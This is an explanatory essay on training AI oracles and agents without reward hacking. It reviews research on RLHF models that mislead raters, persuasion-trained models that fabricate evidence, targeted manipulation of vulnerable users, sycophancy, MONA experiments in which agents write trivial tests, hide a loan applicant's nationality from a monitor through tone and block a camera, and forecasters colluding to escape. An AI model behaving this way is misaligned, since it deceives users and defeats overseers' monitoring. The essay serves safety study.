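Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example in which option A succeeds half the time and option B a quarter of the time. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the user picks A, and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the user picks B, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike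 can prevent this when there is a single forecaster and the user always picks the option that looks best.

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and rewards each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose one forecaster tells the same lie about A while its rival is honest. If the user goes by the more favourable forecast for each option, they still pick A. The liar's expected score is −0.92 and its rival's is −0.69, so the liar's expected reward is −0.22. If both are honest, each has an expected reward of zero whichever option the user picks, so neither gains from an outcome being easy to predict.

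Hudson proves that, under this rule, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, they all report honestly on the best option and the user chooses it. He also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competitive score can achieve this. The proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasts about rejected options never receive a score, so they may be somewhat inaccurate.

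Hudson tested the idea on small networks with eight options and eight outcomes. With ordinary scoring, the networks became better at predicting the chosen option but worse overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a network had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive did, at least when the two competing forecasts differed. This was a toy environment, and Hudson says tests on real data are still needed.

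The options also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A forecaster who predicts that he won't enjoy the meal can lead him to order something cheap, which helps make the prediction true. For the startup, the options would have to cover how much each investor puts in and how hard everyone works.

Collusion is harder here than with the other designs. The scores always add up to zero, so the forecasters can't all gain, even over many questions. They can't punish an honest rival either, because a forecaster that reports the true probabilities never has an expected score below zero. But these limits hold only if the forecasters value nothing except the score. If they value escape more, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, two forecasters could give the same manipulative forecast, score zero each, and both escape.

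## Question-answerers trained on human approval

A counterfactual oracle is scored against a fact that becomes known later, such as a company's profit. Most questions have no such fact. For example, no later event will settle which of two summaries of a contract is better. Chatbot developers therefore usually ask people which answers they prefer and train the model to produce more answers like those. This is approval training, and its usual form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

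A model trained this way may have no actuators and no stake in profits or share prices, but its score depends on what a person concludes after reading its answer. Training therefore still selects answers for their effects on one small part of the world, the rater's judgment.

If raters reject every answer they recognise as false, the nearest unblocked strategy is to give a false answer they don't detect. Such an answer gets as much approval as a true one. It may get more, because the true answer to a hard question is often "nobody knows", while a false answer can be as neat as the rater would like.

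### Being right and seeming right

Let $q$ be the share of questions that the model answers correctly, $c$ the chance that a rater approves a correct answer, and $m$ the chance that a rater approves a wrong one. The approval rate is then

$$qc + (1-q)m$$

Training can raise the approval rate by making the model right more often or by making its answers more convincing. Suppose the model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. Getting another 10% of the questions right would add 4 points, while making wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 50% of them would add 5. If raters were excellent, approving 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, the same gain in correctness would add 9 points, and a 10-point rise in approval of wrong answers would still add 5. Harder questions increase the relative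 gain from being convincing, because the model is wrong more often and raters find it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones.

In practice, people rarely score the answers directly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards. Correctness, $R^{*}$, is what developers want, and establishing it can take several experts with no time limit. The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is one person's judgment under time pressure. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, comes from a program that imitates human ratings, often a second neural network called a reward model. Developers use this program because paying people to read every answer the model produces in training would cost too much.

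So for much of its training, an approval-trained model is more like a design search than a salesman, because it produces whatever a fixed program scores highly. An answer that exploits a flaw in the program but doesn't fool people does limited harm, because they throw it away, as they would the barely readable summaries that one earlier system produced to score well on an automatic measure. An answer that exploits the program and also fools people is more dangerous. This can happen because the program learned from people's ratings and may make the same mistakes they do.

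### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with an answer key, so they could compare approval with correctness. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. They used small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, and trained each to imitate good examples before RLHF.

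For reading, they tried two training rewards. One came from a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The other came from a general reward model that imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

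People then judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF, on 250 questions per task. On the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. On the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per question and could run each program on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

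| Setup | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. After the task-specific training, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain the errors, since the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

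In the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF, but after RLHF the evidence was more plausible and the arguments kept to one side. In the programming task, the RLHF model wrote tangled code with fewer of the errors that people look for first. One of its wrong programs passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its simpler layout made the mistake easy to find.

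Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these models.

### The passage that the reward model never saw

These results are weaker evidence than they first appeared that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) went through the code and report, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that both reward models for the reading task scored answers without seeing the passage, so they could only reward arguments for sounding right.

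The model in training also saw little of each passage, because the code cut the text to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text was enough to answer the question, and it judged the text insufficient in about 87% of cases. When they re-ran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

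In the formula, $q$ was stuck near one half, so training could raise approval only through $c$ and $m$, by making arguments more convincing whether they were right or wrong.

The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

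Chandna and colleagues corrected one experiment, the reading task with the general reward. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% after training in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but accuracy no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation. The choice of model or the prompting also mattered, but they did not find out which, partly because they lacked computing time.

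They did not repeat any of the human ratings. They also did not retrain models on the programming task or with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. The corrected model still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. Real raters have no time to check a long article, they argued, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision. They also said that cutting texts short is common in popular training software, and that they had never prompted or rewarded the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices and presents its method as standard. (A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs, without the passage.)

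The reply is partly right, since nobody reads 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the human raters had the passage on screen and could look for a quotation in it, which the reward model could not. The raters' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model.

The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that when neither the model nor its scorer can tell which answer is right, RLHF can produce wrong answers that real people accept more often. The reading experiments don't show that competent RLHF does this. The programming result is probably sounder, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the paper explains its deliberate choice of a weak reward. In the programming experiment, the model exploited loopholes in its evaluator, much as the kernel searches did, and the exploit also worked on tests that people wrote later.

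The narrower result is still relevant to oracles, because people want an oracle for questions whose answers they can't check. But the comparison is imperfect, because the model in the reading task usually couldn't know the answer, while a good oracle often would and could win approval by giving it. A false answer would win more approval only when it was more convincing than the true one.

### A prosecutor and a simulated juror

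Missing information can't explain what Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found, because their models had all the evidence in front of them. The material was 1,221 criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, played the prosecutor and had three turns to make its case. A larger Qwen model played the juror and reported after each turn how likely it was to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward was

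$$\mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's probability of convicting at the start and $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third turn. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

Before training, Qwen3-8B raised the stubborn juror's probability by 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the increase was 86 points. On the 100 trials held out of training, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. For example, in the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for murder, after a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the model falsely claimed that no one had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

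The trained models also fabricated substantially more than before outside the courtroom, when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better.

Wei and colleagues then examined which of 42 persuasive techniques were associated with large changes in the juror's belief, after controlling for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the most effective, as was logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a technique was honest, so training could amplify whichever techniques appeared first.

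When shown claims they had invented and asked whether each was a true fact about the case, the models sometimes said yes, so some of the fabrication was not lying in the ordinary sense. They said yes more often when they were still playing the prosecutor, and they got worse at spotting fabrications as training went on.

To reduce dishonesty, Wei and colleagues taught models to recognise when they had made something up. The models became almost perfect at this, but they used about as many dishonest techniques as before. Explaining in the prompt which techniques were allowed helped a little at first, and fine-tuning on honest examples helped more, but both effects faded as training continued. Some models identified a technique as forbidden in their written reasoning just before using it.

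Penalties worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden technique that an AI auditor found. After 200 steps, the number of these techniques per case had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. It fell by 72% and 60% if the models had first learned from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini. But the penalties also limited how persuasive the models became. With penalties but no honest examples, the shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter during training. Pressure on the juror declined more than distortion of the facts.

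These reductions may also look better than they are. The same Qwen model was the juror, the auditor that imposed the penalties and the judge of the final results. If the prosecutor learned a dishonest technique that this model doesn't notice, it would appear in the figures as an improvement.

The experiment has two larger limits as evidence about oracles. Persuasion was the stated goal, and a prosecutor's job invites one-sided argument in a way that answering questions does not. The juror was also a language model, which may be swayed by different things than a person would be. The form of the reward does carry over, because in both cases it depends on what the reader believes afterwards. The models had all the evidence but still invented more, because doing so increased their reward.

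### When users do the rating

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from ordinary users, who rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down in their own conversations. They doubt that much is known about how far annotator feedback leads to misleading answers in practice, but they say user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In some runs, only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, and the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

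The reward favours manipulating only vulnerable users. A model that manipulated everybody might lose more approval from the other 98% of users than it gained from the vulnerable 2%, but a model that can tell the two groups apart gains approval from the 2% without losing any from the rest. Selective manipulation is also hard to catch, because a tester who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

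In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

A system can be sycophantic without a plan or a model of the user's psychology. Most people think their own opinions are correct, so an answer that agrees with them looks correct to them. Users noticed this case quickly because the flattery was heavy and everyone received it, whereas the manipulation in Williams and Carroll's simulations was subtler and targeted only some users.

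### How well people judge what they read

The room for this kind of loophole depends on $m$, the chance that people accept a wrong answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

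True claims had an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their own answer. Flattery was the technique most closely associated with success. The researchers had picked questions that people find hard, with average accuracy of 47% on a choice between two answers. This makes the result close to a worst case, but hard questions are also the ones people would ask an oracle.

Current AI systems are very good at persuasion when asked to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, leading competitive debaters, including four world champions, argued for policies they had chosen and researched in advance. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI systems shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another, AI was more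 than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They wrote 294 words per message, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with how much of what it told them was false (a correlation of 0.05).

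Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for politics but helps little in training, because the rater gives a verdict within minutes.

All these systems were instructed to persuade, so the experiments measure their ability to do so, not how approval training affects that ability. Some evidence suggests that approval training adds little. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read political texts from several versions of a small model. Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. However, this second stage used a fixed collection of arguments,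 so the model could not try new ones and keep what worked, as it could in reinforcement learning.

### Answer keys and debates

One could reply that weak raters cause this problem. If raters never accepted a wrong answer, $m$ would be zero, and a model could win approval only by answering correctly.

Answer keys come closest to this. Wen and colleagues tested them by training the same models on correctness, rewarding a program only if it passed all its tests and a reading answer only if it was right. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled raters far less than after the usual RLHF. But the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, because the training didn't reward them, and raters often marked themselves unsure. Training on an answer key can therefore make an oracle accurate without giving its users a way to tell that its answers are right.

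The answer key also has to be complete. The two simplest tests for a programming problem are objective, but the model learned to write broken programs that passed them. For many of the questions people most want to ask, such as which of two economic policies will do less harm, nobody has an answer key.

Debate is a proposal for those questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, which gets the reward. Each system can gain by exposing the other's false claims, much as Hudson's competing forecasters gain when a rival misreports. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent.

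Debate experiments using reading questions like those in Wen and colleagues' study have had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that two-turn debates didn't help people answer hard questions. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. Their judges also had a tool that checked whether a quotation appeared in the passage, which would have caught some of the evidence that Wen and colleagues' model made up.

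In a debate, the judge's opinion still decides the score. A persuasive falsehood loses only if the judge finds the rebuttal more persuasive, and a debater might make more claims than its opponent has room to answer. Equal length limits would help with that, and the results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that short messages also remove much of an AI's persuasive power. Jones and colleagues found a weak advantage for truth, but their participants heard only one side, so the finding is less of an objection to debate than it seems.

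Debate probably lowers $m$ on questions that one good quotation or counterexample can settle. It is less likely to help when the evidence is a long calculation or a trained intuition that the honest side can't put into words for the judge. Some developers prefer to change what the training rewards, by having an overseer approve each step before anyone sees its results, or to remove the rater and train only on fixed data.

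## Training one step at a time: the MONA experiments

Developers who train chatbots with human ratings usually reward one reply at a time. An agent that works for a day, writing files and running code, is harder to judge because its early actions can change how people or programs score its later ones. If developers reward only the final result, training favours any early action that raises the final score, including interfering with the scoring.

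In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a middle course between that kind of agent and a system that never acts. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The system still takes as many steps as the task needs, but it is rewarded for each step immediately, and nothing that happens later changes that reward. Much of the reward is an overseer's approval, which is a forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer is either a person or a model standing in for one.

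The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who described approval-directed agents in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say their notion of approval draws on Christiano's proposals.

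### Two training targets

Let $s_i$ be the situation at step $i$ and $r(s_i, a)$ the reward for taking action $a$ there. The two methods train a system towards different choices:

$$\text{Ordinary: } \arg\max_{a} \left( r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right] \right) \qquad \text{MONA: } \arg\max_{a} \left( r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a) \right)$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the sum covers the rewards for all later steps up to the last one, $T$. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. MONA drops the sum, keeps the immediate reward $r^{I}$, and adds the approval $r^{A}$, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later.

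Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its reward for the second step is the share of its own tests that the program passes. With invented numbers and no discounting of future rewards, its choice of tests might look like this.

| | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

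Ordinary training compares the totals, so it makes trivial tests more common. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08 when it adjusts how the agent writes tests, so trivial tests become rarer. The agent still gets 1.00 for a program that passes trivial tests, but MONA doesn't use that reward to reinforce the earlier choice to write them.

This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as it rates the trivial tests slightly lower than the thorough ones. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of the MONA team argued that this will often happen, because steps that only prepare for a later hack tend to look odd, and people rate odd steps lower even if they can't say what is wrong with them.

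Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument with the kind of diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for oracles. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows lead from each action through later situations to every later reward. In MONA, they lead only to the current reward and approval, so the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the overseer.

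Many developers already reward individual steps but then train on the sum of those rewards, so rewarding steps is not enough by itself. In the main experiments, ordinary training and MONA received the same feedback at each step and differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier actions.

### Tests that are easy to pass

The first experiment models a situation in which people depend on an AI to help check its own work. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but was not instructed to score how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for long code.

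The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and measured real performance with better tests not used in training.

After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returns its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always return the same value. These programs earned high rewards but did badly on the better tests. The MONA model earned less of this faulty reward but did much better on those tests, and for the sorting problem it wrote a program that sorts. The researchers ran each method ten times.

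Filan pointed out that this explanation is incomplete, because a trivial test is still correct. A scorer that checked only correctness would give it full marks, and MONA would not discourage it. Lindner replied that the scorer probably gave fuller tests higher scores without being told to, and that a human rater would too. The team never tried rewarding correctness alone. If they did, the outcome would depend on which tests the model tended to write before training.

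### A loan summary that leaked nationality

The second experiment tested whether training can teach a model to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The model summarised an invented loan application, and a monitor reduced its reward if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The model then had to accept or reject the loan, seeing only its own summary. It gained 1 for the right answer and lost 1 for the wrong one.

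The researchers built the data so that "accept" was right for every Welsh applicant and "reject" for every English one. Checking whether income exceeded expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

Ordinary training produced a nearly perfect score, and the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Switching nationalities across the data while keeping the right answers the same sharply lowered the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

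The MONA model scored about 0.4, and switching the nationality made no difference. Its accuracy was 70% instead of almost 100%, as the designers wanted. But MONA also gave the model no reward for including useful facts in its summaries. Lindner thinks this did little harm because the applications were short enough for the model to repeat almost everything. With a long document, the overseer would have to reward useful summaries as well.

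The monitor probably didn't cause the model to avoid open mentions of nationality, though it failed to stop the model from conveying nationality through tone. The change of tone looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, since the monitor penalised open mentions. But in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

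The researchers also tested whether the leak required coordination between the two steps, by giving the summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the summaries' tone influenced this copy nearly as much as it influenced the model being trained. Later, the trained model extracted much more information from its own summaries than the copy did, so it had learned to decode information hidden in the first step's summaries.

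### Blocking the camera

The third experiment is a game about tampering with a sensor. An agent on a 4×4 grid earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points for every move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can score twice by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view.

In the game, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked, from one step (MONA) to the full 50. They computed the approval from a policy that plays the game as intended, and sometimes added random errors to the approval. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. With larger errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to play well, but the researchers could still find a horizon that gave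 good play without hacking. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the game at all.

Repeating the comparison with a neural network gave the same contrast. Another network started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed that behavior. This suggests that MONA can undo the hack as well as keep an agent from stumbling on it.

The approval in this game was unusually good, because the researchers derived it from a complete solution to the game. Someone who had that solution could have programmed the agent to follow it. Ordinary training also reliably went wrong in all three settings, which it doesn't always do. In an auction game that the team left out of its main results, two agents could have profited by agreeing who would win each round at a tiny price. During ordinary training they tried several ways to signal how much they could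 pay, but then went back to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

### Hacks that fit in one step

In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each of its own tests. The model can do this in the second step alone, so MONA doesn't prevent it. The penalty for long code kept this trick from increasing the model's reward.

An agent can also use a single step to give an answer that impresses the overseer without being useful, such as one of the persuasive falsehoods that approval training can produce. Lindner told Filan that RLHF, as developers usually practise it, is already a kind of MONA, because it optimises single responses. MONA therefore shares this weakness with RLHF. If the agent explained each action, the overseer could judge it better, but training would then also reward explanations for sounding good.

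Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are easier to catch and usually do less harm, since a single step gives an agent fewer ways to undermine its evaluation. How well this holds depends on the length of the step, which could be one click or an hour of work. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people can't undo. Longer steps allow more inventive work but are harder to judge. For a system far more capable than people, the safe length might be very short, and nobody knows how to calculate it.

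MONA also limits the agent to steps whose value the overseer can see. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who later called it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. Lee and the commentators found the move strange but took it seriously, so a panel of experts with enough time might have approved it.

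A MONA agent can do better than its overseer, because recognising a good move is easier than finding one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval measures how well an expert would do from the resulting position, a perfectly trained MONA agent scores at least as well as the expert. They don't say how much better than the expert it would do on a realistic task. Filan suggested finding out by training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur.

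### When approval comes from outcomes

If the approval equals the expected sum of all later rewards, MONA has the same training target as ordinary reinforcement learning. So its protection depends on the approval leaving out the rewards a hack would bring.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to an untrained copy of the model, had the copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. The model in training gained nothing from its own later decisions, but it still learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decisions.

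A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward. An overseer who used the market price as approval would then reward the leak without knowing it.

An overseer's forecasts can also lead training to reward outcomes indirectly. Filan developed this objection from a 2020 essay by the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI proposes a company structure, and the overseer correctly predicts large profits but doesn't see that they will come from something dishonest. The overseer approves, and training reinforces the first step of the hack. This wouldn't happen if the overseer had failed to foresee the profits, or had foreseen how the company would make them. Lindner agreed that this was possible but found it hard to think of realistic cases. Such cases may be fairly common, though, since people often give work to an expert or a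 program whose results they trust but whose methods they can't follow.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath tried different ways of building the approval. Heath is an independent researcher, and the paper has not been peer reviewed, unlike the original MONA paper, which Farquhar and colleagues published at a major machine-learning conference.

| Training in the camera game | Blocked the camera | Played as intended |
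|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, approval from a known solution | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that the original team released, not from a new neural-network experiment, so they only confirm what those files contain. For the last row, which is new, Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended play and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

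None of the runs with learned approval returned to heavy hacking, but most failed at the game. The best run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce good play or bring the hacking back. The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from. These are easy to get in a small game, but MONA is meant for hacks that people can't recognise.

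### A short-sighted method can train a far-sighted system

MONA's training is myopic, but the system it trains may still plan ahead. Developers could also select for outcomes without changing the training rule, by training several agents with MONA and keeping the one with the best final results. That would add an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested. A company whose competitors train directly on outcomes would have a strong reason to do this.

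Before MONA training begins, a language model may also have learned from human text how to plan. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with goals of its own might choose a step that commits its future self to those goals. MONA gives no extra reward for such a step, but it doesn't discourage the step either if the overseer sees nothing wrong with it.

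## Language models trained only to predict text

Developers who use MONA on a language model start with one that has already learned to predict text. They could instead use that model without further training. A model with only this first stage of training, called pre-training, is a base model. Nobody has rewarded it for achieving anything, so one might expect it to have no goals of its own and no reason to look for loopholes.

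### Why a text predictor might be safe

At each position in a document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a document $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. Like any forecaster trained on old records, the model can't change the documents that decide its score. It also can't make later text easier to predict, because the training program feeds in the real next token after each prediction, whatever the model predicted.

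Some researchers call such a model a simulator. If a prompt begins a story about a smuggler, the model may continue it with a clever plan for crossing the border, but it may just as easily have the smuggler arrested. The plan serves the character's goal, and the next prompt can call for a customs officer with the opposite goal. It is hard to name any outcome in the world that the model itself favours across all these stories.

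*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the most detailed case for using such models. It treats a language model as a predictor of what certain "cameras" will record, meaning the process that collected the training text. A prompt gives the model the first part of a recording, and the model infers what kind of world would produce it and what would come next. Hubinger and colleagues want a myopic predictor, which makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never sacrifices accuracy on one to make later ones easier. Such a predictor would not take over the world's computers to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

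### How deployed assistants differ

Most people never use a base model. Before releasing a chatbot, developers train it further on example conversations and usually apply reinforcement learning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that the later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In a plain-language account of this idea, Anthropic says that before the later training, the Assistant is "pure roleplay".

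If this is right, a deployed chatbot is still a simulator, but it nearly always simulates the same character. Training that rewards results has shaped that character, so a chatbot's good or bad behaviour is weak evidence about models trained only to predict text.

### Asking for what a successful author would write

A predictor with no goals can still produce loopholes if the prompt asks for success. Suppose a programming contest has a flawed scoring program. One percent of authors exploit the flaws, and half of them reach a top score. The other 99% solve the problem as intended, and 1% of them reach a top score. A user writes a prompt saying that the solution below got a top score, and the model continues. The chance that the author of such a solution exploited a loophole is

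$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.005}{0.0149} \approx 34\%$$

An accurate predictor will therefore write an exploit about a third of the time, although only one author in 100 uses one. The prompt selects for exploits, much as a best-of-$n$ program does, even though the predictor was not trained to raise the score.

If the contest is new, the model can't copy an old exploit. To predict what an author who exploits the scoring program would write, it has to work out which flaw that author would find. It might use rules of thumb instead of trying possibilities one by one, but its prediction will be poor unless it resembles what the author's search would have found.

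Banning one trick in the prompt does little to prevent exploits. Suppose authors who exploit loopholes use ten tricks equally often and with equal success, and the user adds to the prompt that the author did not use the first one. The chance of an exploit falls only from 34% to 31%, because the other nine tricks still work. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem again, even though the model isn't optimizing for the score.

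The user could instead write that the author solved the problem honestly. That helps only if exploiting authors seldom make the same claim. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, a prompt can specify what the cameras record but not the facts behind the recording. They gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote that the report contained a full solution. The second prompt produced a text that claims success, which is easier to predict than a text that succeeds. (This version of GPT-3.5 had also had reinforcement learning, so it was not a pure predictor.)

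The predicted author may not be human either. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a prompt asking for brilliant research could similarly lead a model to predict an AI author, perhaps one that wrote the text to manipulate its readers. The predictor wouldn't have to be superintelligent for this to be dangerous, since even a rough imitation of a manipulative text might manipulate readers. The inference is the same as in the programming contest, though nobody has seen this happen with a hostile superintelligence.

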